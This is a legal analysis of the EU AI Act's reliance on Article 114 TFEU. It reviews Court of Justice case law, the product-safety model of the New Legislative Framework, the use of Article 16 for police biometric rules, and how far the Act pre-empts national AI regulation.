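# The EU AI Act's internal-market legal basis (Article 114 TFEU) and its product-safety design

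## What Article 114 permits and how EU product-safety law works

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Like every EU law, it needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that gives the Union power to adopt it and sets the procedure for doing so. The preamble to the adopted text, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), cites two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 16, on personal data, supports a few provisions on police use of AI. Article 114, which gives the Union power to harmonise national laws in order to establish the internal market and make it work, supports the rest.

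The internal market is the area in which goods, persons, services and capital move freely between Member States. A law based on Article 114 must help establish that market or improve how it works. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, modelled the AI Act on the safety rules for toys, lifts, machines and medical devices, which routinely do this. Since the first draft in 2021, lawyers have disputed whether the Act's legal basis is sound, how much room it leaves for national AI laws, and whether product-safety law can protect fundamental rights. All three questions depend on law that predates the Act.

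### Conferred powers and the text of Article 114

Under Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), the EU may act only within the powers that the Member States have conferred on it, and all other powers stay with them. Under the same article, the EU may use its powers only where the Member States cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves (subsidiarity), and only as far as the aim requires (proportionality).

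The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union has the same legal value as the treaties, and the EU institutions must respect it in every law they make. But it gives them no additional power to make laws, because Article 6(1) of the Treaty on European Union provides that the Charter "shall not extend in any way the competences of the Union". A legislature that wants to protect job applicants from discriminatory software therefore cannot cite the Charter's ban on discrimination as its authority. It must find a power in the treaties, which contain none on AI. In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Marušić attributes this to the treaties' age, since they were last amended in 2009.

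Article 114(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) lets the European Parliament and the Council (where national governments vote) harmonise national rules through measures "which have as their object the establishment and functioning of the internal market". They use the ordinary legislative procedure, in which a majority of governments can outvote the others. Article 114(2) excludes taxation, the free movement of persons, and the rights and interests of employed persons from this power.

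When the Commission proposes a measure under Article 114 on health, safety, the environment or consumer protection, paragraph 3 requires it to "take as a base a high level of protection" and take account of new scientific findings. Parliament and Council must seek the same objective. Paragraph 3 does not list fundamental rights. Later paragraphs allow a Member State, in narrow cases, to ask the Commission for permission to depart from a harmonised rule.

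Article 114 is not limited to a particular subject. Marušić calls it a functional power, meaning that it extends to whatever the legislature can link to the internal market. Critics therefore suspect that it lets the Union gradually expand into fields where the Member States never gave it power to act.

### How the Court of Justice polices the power

In 1998 the European Parliament and the Council adopted a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship in the Union. They relied mainly on Article 100a of the EC Treaty, the forerunner of Article 114. Germany, which had been outvoted in the Council, asked the Court of Justice to annul the directive. Germany could point to another treaty article that expressly ruled out harmonising national laws to protect human health. The institutions replied that Article 100a allowed them to regulate the internal market, even if a measure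 did not liberalise trade.

On 5 October 2000 the Court sided with Germany in Case C-376/98, known as *Tobacco Advertising*. The judgment still supplies the test for using Article 114, which gives the EU no general power to regulate the internal market. A measure must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for the market's establishment and functioning. Differences between national rules that might, in the abstract, hinder trade or distort competition are not enough, because the Court would then have almost nothing left to review. The legislature may act against future obstacles to trade if they are likely and the measure is designed to prevent them. If it relies on distorted competition, the distortion must be appreciable.

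The Court then went through the ban piece by piece:

- Newspapers and magazines passed. No Member State was blocking foreign titles over their tobacco advertisements, but national laws were growing stricter and obstacles were probable.
- Posters, parasols, ashtrays and cinema spots failed, because banning advertisements on them did nothing to help trade. The Court accepted that a market measure may contain extra bans to stop people from circumventing the main one, but these were plainly not of that kind.
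- Sponsorship passed in part. Differing national rules led organisers to move sports events between countries, which could justify a ban on certain forms of sponsorship but not an outright ban on advertising.
- The advantage that advertising agencies enjoyed in lenient countries was too remote and indirect to count.

The directive was also defective because it let Member States impose stricter rules and contained no clause guaranteeing that products which complied with it could circulate. A magazine publisher could comply and still have no assurance of access to a neighbouring Member State's market. The Court could not save the valid parts without rewriting the text, so it annulled the whole directive.

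The Court held that once a measure meets the internal-market conditions of Article 114, the legislature may rely on the article even if public health is a decisive factor in its choices. Marušić reads the judgment more strictly, as barring the use of Article 114 where a law's real purpose is something like public health and harmonisation is only incidental. But the Court did not rank the directive's aims. It annulled the directive because large parts of it did nothing to improve the internal market, and it later upheld a narrower advertising ban that Parliament and the Council passed in 2003.

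*Vodafone* (Case C-58/08) shows how far the Union can rely on a forecast to justify a law. In 2007 the Union capped what mobile operators could charge for calls made and received abroad. The average retail price was then €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service. Four large operators challenged the cap before the High Court of England and Wales, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

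*The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives the Court's reasoning. Public authorities and consumer associations across the Union regarded roaming prices as a persistent problem, existing law had not brought them down, and Member States were under pressure to act. Member States were therefore likely to adopt differing measures that lowered retail prices but left wholesale charges alone. The risk that such measures would significantly distort competition justified a common rule.

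Once the Court had found a market reason, it gave consumer protection heavy weight. It accepted a cap on retail prices as well as wholesale ones, because operators might not have passed a wholesale saving on to their customers. It also noted that the Commission had studied the alternatives exhaustively and that the cap was exceptional and limited in time. When assessing proportionality, the Court gives the legislature wide discretion over laws that involve complex economic choices, and intervenes only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. The Solicitors Journal's *Keep on roaming* concluded that a realistic possibility of divergence between national rules is now sufficient. Under a 2015 judgment on seal products, which Marušić also discusses, the preamble need only describe the general situation, without specifying which Member States' rules caused the problem, or how many.

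On these precedents, a challenger is unlikely to defeat an Article 114 law by disputing the forecast behind it. Even the tobacco directive passed that part of the test with respect to the press. Questioning what each provision does for trade or competition is more likely to succeed.

### Maximum, minimum and partial harmonisation

A law that satisfies the Court's test can leave Member States a great deal of freedom or hardly any. An EU law might, for example, limit lead in toy-car paint to 20 milligrams per kilogram.

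Under maximum (or full) harmonisation, France may set neither a looser limit of 25 milligrams nor a stricter one of 10. Under minimum harmonisation, the EU rule sets the lowest level of protection allowed, so France may set the limit at 10 but not at 25. Under partial harmonisation, the EU law covers only some subjects. If it regulates the paint on toys but not the noise they make, France may write its own noise rules, within the treaty's general rules on free movement.

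Partial harmonisation can therefore be combined with either of the others. The 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts is both partial and minimum. Its recitals, which vLex's *Opinion of Advocate General* reproduces, confine it to terms that the parties have not individually negotiated and allow Member States to protect consumers more strictly. By contrast, the directive on unfair commercial practices bars Member States from adopting stricter rules "even in order to achieve a higher level of consumer protection", as the Court held in *VTB VAB v Total Belgium and Galatea v Sanoma* (2009), IPPT's report of two Belgian cases. The directive therefore precluded Belgium's general ban on combined offers, in which a seller ties one product to another.

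Lawyers call that loss of national power pre-emption. A Member State can no longer legislate on a matter that EU law has already regulated. How much power it loses depends largely on how widely one defines "the matter", which could be as narrow as paint or as broad as the safety of toys.

### One toy from drawing board to shop

The New Legislative Framework (NLF) is the EU's common model for product laws. Its ancestor, the "New Approach" of 1985, replaced a method under which legislators tried to write technical detail into the directives themselves, and took years over it. A decision of 2008 then set out standard clauses for later product laws to copy. A plastic car for two-year-olds, under the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, shows how the model works. (A regulation adopted in 2025 will replace that directive in 2030 and keeps the same structure.)

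1. The legislature lays down essential requirements in broad terms. A toy must not endanger children when they use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, and parts of toys for children under three must be too big to swallow or inhale.
2. A European standards body turns this into something a factory can measure. At the Commission's request it writes a harmonised standard, and the Commission publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal. For small parts the standard uses a metal cylinder about the size of a small child's throat. A wheel that comes off and fits entirely inside it fails.
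3. A manufacturer that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity: authorities must treat the car as meeting the requirements that the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The standard is voluntary. A manufacturer may solve the problem differently, but then has to prove that its solution works.
4. Before sale comes the conformity assessment. If harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and the manufacturer has applied them, it may do the checking itself and keep a technical file. If not, it must send a sample to a notified body, a testing organisation that a Member State has designated for the job. Lifts always need a notified body.
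5. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the toy. No public authority awards the mark. It is the manufacturer's own statement that the toy complies with the law.
6. The car may now circulate freely. Portugal cannot demand a second test or a larger wheel.
7. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on the market, take samples from shops and importers. They can order a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous toy, and they alert the other Member States. If another government or the Commission objects to such an order, the Commission decides whether it was justified.

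Free movement, the sixth step, connects all this to Article 114 and was missing from the tobacco directive. It also explains why product laws of this type usually require maximum harmonisation. If each country could add its own safety margin, a manufacturer would again have to make a different car for each market.

### The AI Act in outline

Article 1 of the Act, as given in SpringLex's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), lists its first purpose as "to improve the functioning of the internal market", followed by the uptake of trustworthy AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act closely resembles toy-safety law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the Commission's wording to the 2008 decision on products. However, only part of the Act follows the New Legislative Framework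 (NLF) procedure.

The European Commission's *AI Act* prohibits nine practices, among them social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. An amending regulation of July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added the ninth, which covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A company cannot use product-safety procedures to make a forbidden system lawful, whether by following technical standards or by assessing its own compliance, and the system cannot receive a CE mark.

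The NLF applies in full to high-risk systems. A system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) calls the product safety route, covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, where the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. The second covers uses listed in Annex III to the Act, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing creditworthiness. The duties fall mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name.

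The provider must meet broad requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Here too, a system that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system, then signs the declaration and applies the CE mark. A notified body must assess biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment postponed these rules to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

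Unlike toy law, which places no duties on the people who play with toys, the Act's high-risk rules also apply to deployers. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, such as an employer that buys CV-sorting software. Deployers must arrange human oversight, and some, particularly public bodies, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

The transparency duties are simpler and involve no conformity assessment or CE mark. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot and must mark synthetic content as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes.

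General-purpose AI models, such as those used in OpenAI's GPT products and Google's Gemini, are covered by a separate chapter that Parliament and the Council added to the Commission's draft. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises all these providers, rather than the national market surveillance authorities. One element of the NLF applies here, the presumption of conformity for providers who follow harmonised standards. But the European Parliament's research service noted in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested any such standards and was directing providers to a code of practice that carries no such presumption.

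## Why the Commission chose the internal market, and whether it was entitled to

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In the memorandum opening its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), it named Article 114 as the main legal basis and the proper functioning of the internal market as the primary objective. It argued that some Member States were already considering their own rules to make AI safe and compatible with fundamental rights. The Commission expected this to fragment the market, with different national requirements for AI products, their marketing and use, liability and supervision. It also expected providers and users to be less certain which existing and new rules applied to them.

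For the same reason, the Commission proposed a regulation, which applies directly in every Member State. A directive would have left each national parliament to write its own version of the rules.

### How strong was the evidence of fragmentation?

The supporting evidence is in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), published the same day. It lists these national initiatives:

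- Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, had recommended five tiers of regulation, running from no rules for harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous.
- Denmark had launched the prototype of a data ethics seal, Malta had introduced voluntary certification, and Italy planned certificates for ethically developed AI.
- Spain was adopting a code of ethics and considering certification. Finland had issued recommendations on self-regulation.
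- Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands and Portugal were considering whether they needed binding legislation.

None of these was a binding national law on AI. A voluntary Danish seal does not keep a Spanish product out of Denmark. The list is almost no evidence of existing barriers, and only a little evidence of future ones. By comparison, national laws on tobacco advertising in the press were already growing stricter when the EU banned such advertising.

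The Commission had better evidence elsewhere in the same document. Fourteen Member States had signed a 2020 position paper recognising the risk of fragmentation, and all of them had supported coordinated EU action. The Commission also had a plausible account of how barriers would arise. AI companies can move easily, so they might settle in the country with the lightest rules and serve the whole Union from there. Other countries might then restrict access to their markets.

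A footnote in the impact assessment supplies what is probably the best legal argument. It cites *Omega* (Case C-36/02), in which the Court in 2004 let the German authorities ban a laser game that simulated killing people. The ban hindered trade with the British company that supplied the equipment, but it protected human dignity. So a Member State may lawfully keep out a product or service that violates fundamental rights as protected in its own legal order. If Member States disagree about which AI systems violate those rights, the result is differing but lawful trade barriers, which EU legislation can replace with a common rule. On this view, creating an internal market in AI requires protecting fundamental rights.

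The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, approved the assessment in its second opinion, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*, after a negative first opinion. Even so, the Court seldom questions a forecast that national laws will diverge, so the thin list is unlikely to invalidate the legal basis.

### The treaty articles the Commission did not choose

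Four other articles of the TFEU could have supported at least part of an AI law.

| Article | What it allows the EU to do | Vote in the Council | Main drawback for a general AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | Harmonise national rules for the internal market | Qualified majority | Rules must help trade or competition |
| 16 | Protect personal data | Qualified majority | Many AI systems, such as those that control lifts, need no personal data |
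| 19 | Combat discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age | Unanimity | Does not cover physical safety, privacy or manipulation |
| 87(2) | Support cooperation between police forces | Qualified majority | Covers policing only |
| 352 | Pursue a treaty objective where no other article gives the necessary power | Unanimity | Unavailable if another article is sufficient |

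The Commission explained that it used Article 16 because the draft's restrictions on police use of real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in a public square, protect personal data. The Commission also noted that the European Parliament had suggested Article 114 for AI in resolutions of 2017 and 2020. Neither the memorandum nor the impact assessment discusses Article 19 or Article 352 in its passages on legal basis.

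Any explanation for that silence is therefore an inference. The voting rules are an obvious candidate, because a single government could have blocked a law under Article 19 or Article 352. The Commission's 2008 proposal for a broad equal-treatment directive, which needed unanimity, was still stuck in the Council when the Commission presented the AI Act. But there is also an innocent legal explanation. Article 19 is too narrow for a law that covers surgical robots as well as CV-sorting software, and the EU may use Article 352 only when no other Treaty article gives it the necessary powers. Article 114 also offered a ready-made model for product laws, the New Legislative Framework. The published documents do not show how much each consideration mattered to the Commission.

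### The Council's lawyers on police AI

National governments had doubts too. In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a collection of their comments, one government complained that the draft left the division of powers unclear in fields such as employment and law enforcement, which have their own treaty chapters. In April 2022 a Council working party asked the Council's Legal Service for a written opinion on whether the police rules belonged under Article 87(2), on police cooperation.

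The choice of legal basis affected which countries the rules would bind. Under two protocols to the treaties, Denmark stays outside EU laws on policing and criminal justice, and Ireland joins only those it chooses. If the requirements for police AI had been based on Article 87(2), they would not have bound Denmark.

The Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2022) begins with the Court's test for choosing a legal basis. The choice must rest on the law's aim and content, whatever the institutions believe they are doing. If a law has a main purpose and an incidental one, its legal basis must fit the main purpose. A law may have two legal bases only in exceptional cases, where it pursues several inextricably linked aims, none of them is secondary, and the procedures are compatible. Article 114 also cannot be used where the treaties contain a more specific power.

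The Legal Service found that the draft was meant to let AI systems circulate freely while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Public security was not among its stated aims. A law can rest on Article 87(2) only if it is directly linked to preventing crime or to police cooperation, and the Legal Service saw only an indirect link.

It drew support from *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (Case C-482/17). After the Paris attacks of 2015, the EU tightened its 1991 directive on firearms and banned civilians from owning certain semi-automatic weapons. The Czech Republic argued that Article 114 was the wrong legal basis because the law was aimed at crime and terrorism. The Court dismissed the action in December 2019. The amendment was meant to increase public security, but the Court held that harmonising the safety of goods is essential to the internal market because differing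 safety rules obstruct trade. It added that firearms endanger the public as well as their users.

This last point applies well to AI. A job applicant rejected by a CV filter did not buy the filter, just as a shooting victim did not buy the gun. But the analogy is less helpful for policing, because the firearms directive deals with how people acquire and possess goods that cross borders, whereas a police force using facial recognition is exercising a state power.

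On content, the Legal Service argued that the draft regulated how developers built police AI and left the decision to use it to national law. The draft required little of the police beyond following the provider's instructions. Policing, migration and justice were also only three of the eight headings in Annex III, and the Legal Service expected most high-risk systems to be products or parts of products.

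The argument fits the final Act less well. Parliament and Council added duties for deployers, including a rule on searching recorded footage for a suspect. Police who use remote biometric identification for this must obtain authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours. This rule plainly governs how a system is used, but the legislature based it on Article 16 TFEU, which reduces how much of the Act has to be justified under Article 114.

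### Why the Act has a second legal basis

The second half of the opinion defends the use of Article 16 for live facial recognition. The Legal Service had to deal with the European Commission's impact assessment, which had described these rules as "unrelated to the functioning of the internal market". The phrase does not appear in the memorandum's section on legal basis. A dual legal basis requires the rules to be inextricably linked to the Act's market aims, which they could hardly be if the phrase were accurate.

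The Legal Service took the opposite view. It argued that a general, risk-based law on AI may include strict safeguards for one particularly intrusive kind of system, and that those safeguards are inextricably linked to the market objective. This is the weakest step in the opinion, because it explains why the rules fit into the same law but hardly shows that the legislature could not have separated them.

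It had a stronger case for preferring Article 16 to Article 87(2). The draft limited how police could process biometric data, and Article 16 is the treaty's specific power for protecting people when public authorities process their data. The draft created no new police powers and no system for sharing information. The Legal Service relied on an Advocate General's opinion about an agreement to send airline passenger data to Canada. The Court's 2017 ruling on that agreement required Article 16 and Article 87(2) together. But the agreement existed partly to supply data to security authorities, while the AI Act restricts what police may do with data.

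Article 16 also has a drawback, because the protocols exempt Ireland and Denmark from data-protection rules based on it where those rules concern forms of police or criminal-justice cooperation that do not bind the two countries. The Legal Service accepted that the limits on live facial recognition would not apply to the Irish and Danish police in those cases. The final Act extends the exemption to its rules on predicting whether individuals will commit crimes and on police use of biometric categorisation. Denmark, for example, must follow the Article 114 requirements for the design of police AI, but not the Act's limits on live facial recognition.

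### How does a ban on state conduct help trade?

Academic lawyers had raised a more basic objection a year before the opinion. Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021), in *The European Commission’s Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, saw the proposal as part of a habit of treating Article 114 as a general power over commercial law. They doubted that the proposal met the *Tobacco Advertising* test, especially where it banned social scoring by public authorities and restricted live facial recognition by the police. It is not clear how stopping a public authority from using an AI system removes a barrier to trade.

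They also doubted Article 16 as a legal basis, because the bans protect other fundamental rights and democratic values more directly than they protect data. They pointed out that rules on prior authorisation usually belong to national police law or criminal procedure.

Article 114 can reasonably be defended as a basis for the social-scoring ban, because the draft banned companies from selling such systems as well as authorities from using them. Public bodies are also customers, so if France banned scoring software and Italy bought it, an Italian supplier could not sell the same product in both countries. The Legal Service cited EU directives on public procurement and on the accessibility of public-sector websites as precedents for binding public bodies under Article 114.

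A uniform ban does not help that supplier sell anything, but the Court has accepted outright bans under Article 114. In 2004, in *Swedish Match* (Case C-210/03), it upheld the EU's ban on tobacco for oral use, partly because some Member States had already introduced their own bans. The Commission could not point to any comparable national laws on social scoring. The closest national initiative it listed was the German advisory body's proposal to ban the most dangerous systems.

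In *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (Case C-465/00), a 2003 case on data protection, the Court held that a law under the internal-market article need not have a link to free movement in every situation it covers. By that reasoning, the ban on social scoring can apply even to a city council that writes its own scoring software and never buys or sells any. The final Act also bans social scoring by private companies, which the draft did not. This gives the ban a clearer connection with the market, since it now applies to banks, landlords and platforms as well as the state.

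Live facial recognition is harder to bring under Article 114, because the Act bans only its use by police and still lets companies sell the equipment. The Legal Service also recorded that few Member States, if any, had passed laws specifically allowing police to use it, so there was little divergence to remove. The remaining basis is Article 16, and the doubts of Ebers and colleagues about it seem overstated, because live facial recognition cannot work without processing biometric data. Prior authorisation is also a familiar data-protection safeguard, which the Court has required before police may consult stored telephone records.

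Another, less discussed weakness is that Article 114(2) excludes measures on the rights and interests of employed persons, yet the final Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. This duty probably survives the main-purpose test because it is a small part of a much larger law, but a separate law on AI at work would be harder to justify under Article 114.

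Article 114 better supports the 2026 ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images ("nudifier" apps) than it supports the original ban on scoring by public authorities. The 2026 ban's main motive is not commercial, but it covers software that anyone can sell across borders through an app store, and differing national bans would directly affect that trade.

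The ban was added by amendment, which also matters because the Court held in the firearms case that once the EU has harmonised a field under Article 114, it may adapt the law to new circumstances and dangers. The legislature did have another power available for part of the problem. It used the treaty's criminal-justice articles to adopt a 2024 directive on violence against women, which requires Member States to punish people who make and publish sexual deepfakes of others without consent. That directive does not bind Denmark, whereas the AI Act's ban removes the tool from the market there and in the rest of the EU.

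### From a market with safeguards to a regulated market

Parliament and Council changed how the Act describes its purpose. In the Commission's draft, which EU Monitor reproduces, recital 1 began with the functioning of the internal market. It then presented health, safety and fundamental rights as "overriding reasons of public interest", EU lawyers' term for grounds that can justify restricting trade. Article 1 of the draft only listed the kinds of rules the law contained.

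The final Article 1 opens instead with the Act's purposes. The internal market still comes first, but health, safety and fundamental rights are now aims in their own right, and democracy, the rule of law, environmental protection and support for innovation are named. Recital 1 repeats most of this, and recital 2 adds that the Act should be applied in line with the values in the Charter.

The factual case for Article 114 hardly changed between the draft and the final Act. Recital 2 of the draft referred to Member States that had "already explored" national rules, and recital 3 of the final Act uses the same words three years later. The expanded list of public values also depends on Article 114, because Article 16 supports only the police provisions.

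Marušić (2025) sees the Act as part of a wider shift in how the EU uses Article 114, from mainly opening up a common market to constructing a "common regulated market" with public interests built into it. This is a persuasive description of recent digital legislation, but it needs care as a statement of the EU's powers because it resembles the argument that the institutions lost in *Tobacco Advertising*. Although the Court of Justice has since accepted many laws with a strong public-interest purpose, it still requires them to improve the market's functioning.

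The new wording does little to weaken the Act's legal basis under that test, since the Court looks at content as well as declared aims. The drafting of the free-movement guarantee may matter more. The tobacco directive had no such guarantee. The AI Act includes a guarantee that Member States will not restrict AI systems unless the Act allows them to, but it is in recital 1, whereas EU product laws usually put it in an article, where it is binding.

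### Challenges in court

A Member State has a little over two months from publication to ask the Court of Justice to annul an EU law. For the AI Act that period ended in early October 2024, and no government appears to have brought an action. The period for the July 2026 amendment ended in the autumn of 2026. Companies and individuals can rarely bring such actions against legislation, because they must show that it concerns them directly and individually.

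They can still challenge the Act indirectly. A company fined by a national authority can argue in a national court that the underlying prohibition is invalid. Only the Court of Justice may declare an EU law invalid, so a national judge who takes the argument seriously must refer the question there, as the High Court did in *Vodafone*. The Commission itself supervises general-purpose AI models, so a provider of such a model could instead contest a fine before the EU's General Court and argue in the same action that the Act lacks a proper legal basis.

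Even a successful challenge would probably remove only one provision. The Court had to annul the whole tobacco directive, but the AI Act's prohibitions are easier to separate from the rest of the law. Without the ban on social scoring, for example, the requirements for CV-sorting software would work as before.

A pending case about a different law could affect the argument. Hungary challenged the European Media Freedom Act on 10 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit against the European Union over alleged invalidity of Regulation (EU) 2024/1083*. That law protects editorial independence and media pluralism, and it also rests on Article 114. Hungary's first plea, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, is that media services are both cultural and economic, and that the law does not regulate their economic side. The treaty allows the EU to support national cultural policies but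 not to harmonise them.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group, submitted observations defending the law. The case was still pending in January 2026, when Liberties wrote *Case C-486/24* (2026). On its website, Liberties calls Hungary's sovereignty argument untenable and reports that no other Member State supported Hungary. No judgment had emerged by early December 2026, so the case has not changed the law on Article 114.

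A Hungarian victory would not automatically endanger the AI Act, because most of it governs products and services that companies sell. The provisions on education, such as the requirements for exam-scoring software, would be the most exposed, because the treaty excludes harmonisation in education too. Their defenders would reply that the Act regulates the software and leaves schools to decide what to teach and how to examine it.

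## Whether the Act stops Member States from regulating AI themselves

A law under Article 114 has to remove differences between national rules, so it takes some power away from national parliaments. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the Commission's draft of the AI Act could prevent Member States from regulating even AI systems for which the EU had set no rules.

### A wide scope with few duties

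The internal market is a shared competence, so Member States may legislate only to the extent that the EU has not. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore asked which field the draft occupied. Its stated subject, in the first article, was harmonised rules for the marketing, putting into service and use of AI systems in general. It defined AI systems broadly enough to include logic-based and statistical software. Yet nearly all of its duties applied to a small subset of those systems, chiefly the high-risk ones.

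Product laws usually allow a lighter conformity assessment for less dangerous products, and they do not normally harmonise matters on which they impose no requirements. Under the draft Act, by contrast, a pricing algorithm that was not on the high-risk list would be subject to almost no EU requirements, and a Member State might be unable to add its own. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this a "cliff edge" and thought it hard to justify, since many systems outside the list also threaten fundamental rights.

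They considered the marketing of all AI systems fully harmonised, so a Member State would need the Commission's permission to cap the carbon footprint of AI systems sold on its territory. They found the draft less clear on the use of AI systems. Earlier laws under the New Legislative Framework had placed no duties on people who use a product after it is installed, so there was little precedent. The draft could hardly be a general minimum standard, because its first recital ruled out national restrictions on use "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". But it might be a partial harmonisation that left other aspects of use to national law.

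The Court of Justice had upheld a tobacco law in this way in *Philip Morris* (Case C-547/14, 2016). The law, a 2014 directive, regulated cigarette packets, including the size of health warnings, and allowed Member States to add further packaging requirements. Tobacco companies argued that this permission made the directive an unlawful use of Article 114, since a Member State could still keep compliant packets off its market. The Court replied that Member States could add requirements only on aspects of packaging that the directive had not harmonised. They could not demand larger warnings, but they could regulate the colour of the rest of the packet. The Court held that removing some obstacles to trade was enough for Article 114.

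The Court could read the directive this way because its text covered only "certain aspects" of packaging, referred to aspects it did not regulate, and contained an express clause on further national rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found nothing comparable covering the whole draft AI Act. One clause preserved other national duties, but only for users of high-risk systems. Oddly, this left national rules on the use of high-risk systems better protected from pre-emption than national rules on the use of other systems.

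Where the Act leaves a matter open, the treaty's rules on free movement still apply. In 2009 the Court held that Italy's ban on motorcycles towing trailers restricted trade, because people will not buy a trailer they may not use. But it upheld the ban on grounds of road safety. A national restriction on using AI could face the same challenge, and the government would have to show that the restriction was proportionate.

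### What the final Act leaves open

The final Act keeps the broad first article and the warning in recital 1. Its definition of AI is narrower, since it now turns on a system's capacity to infer how to produce outputs, and recital 12 leaves out software that only executes rules written by people. The Act also contains several express openings for national law, most of which Parliament and Council added:

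- Article 2(11) allows Member States to keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are "more favourable to workers", and to allow collective agreements that are.
- Article 5(5) lets each Member State decide whether its police may use live facial recognition at all, as the draft already did. Parliament and Council added the option of stricter national laws on its use.
- Article 26(10) allows stricter laws on searching recorded footage with biometric identification.
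- Article 50(6) preserves other national transparency duties for deployers.

These clauses answer part of the 2021 criticism, but they can also support an argument against Member States' power to regulate. Because Parliament and Council listed the cases in which Member States may go further, a court could infer that Member States may not do so in other cases. The contrary argument is that the only general bar on national restrictions is in a recital, and a recital cannot create a prohibition that the articles do not contain.

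The Act's legal basis makes the Court unlikely to accept that second argument as it applies to providers. If each Member State could add its own conditions of sale, the Act would do little for trade and would look more like the tobacco advertising directive that the Court annulled. The Court interpreted the 2014 tobacco directive in the way that kept it valid, and it has good reason to do the same here by treating the providers' duties as exhaustive.

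### Duties on use as a minimum

The argument that Member States remain free to regulate is stronger for deployers. In its 2022 opinion on police AI, the Legal Service of the Council of the European Union described the draft's duties on users as "minimum conditions of use" that national law would complement.

The opinion helps Member States but is not fully consistent. One paragraph describes the draft as containing harmonised rules on the use of AI systems, while the next finds none on the use of high-risk systems, apart from live biometric identification. The lawyers were defending Article 114 against the claim that the draft regulated policing, which gave them a reason to play down the draft's effect on the use of AI. Parliament and Council later gave deployers more duties. But under Article 26(3) of the final Act, at least the duties to follow the provider's instructions and arrange human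 oversight still leave deployers' other duties under national law in place.

Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, makes the same distinction between selling and using AI systems. Providers' duties are both a minimum and a maximum, because differing product rules would directly obstruct trade. The Article 27 duty to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before use is only a minimum. Nobody has to deploy a high-risk system, so a public body may investigate more thoroughly than Article 27 requires and then decide not to use the system. A local authority could also assess a spam filter, which the Act does not require, if it feared that the filter would block emails from people in a mental health crisis.

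Gill-Pedro argues that a decision not to deploy AI does not obstruct trade because it is comparable to a "selling arrangement". The term comes from *Keck*, a 1993 judgment in which the Court held that rules on how shops sell goods generally fall outside the treaty's ban on trade restrictions if they affect domestic and imported goods equally. The comparison works well for one authority's choice, which is a customer declining to buy, but less well for a national law that restricts what every authority or bank may use, because the Court examined restrictions on use more strictly in the trailers case. Gill-Pedro accepts that the argument does not cover complete bans on use, or authorities that coordinate their decisions to protect domestic suppliers.

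### Five national rules

The distinction between providers and deployers makes it possible to predict how most national rules would fare.

If Spain required CV-sorting software to pass a national accuracy test before sale, the rule would almost certainly fail a legal challenge. The Act already regulates the accuracy of high-risk systems, and a provider that has completed the conformity assessment should be able to sell the same product throughout the EU. Spain might instead require employers to test the software they use, and rely on the clause for workers. It would have to show that the clause also protects job applicants, who do not yet work for the employer. If vendors had to redesign their software to pass the employers' tests, a court could also treat the testing duty as a disguised product requirement.

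A national duty to consult workers before introducing hiring software would probably be allowed under the Act. The Act only requires employers to inform workers and their representatives, but Article 2(11) allows more protective rules, and recital 92 expressly leaves national duties to consult intact. German works councils, for instance, already have a say over technical equipment that can monitor employees. However, the treaty's free-movement rules still apply despite Article 2(11). Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed to *Viking* and *Laval*, two 2007 judgments in which the Court applied those rules to industrial action by trade unions.

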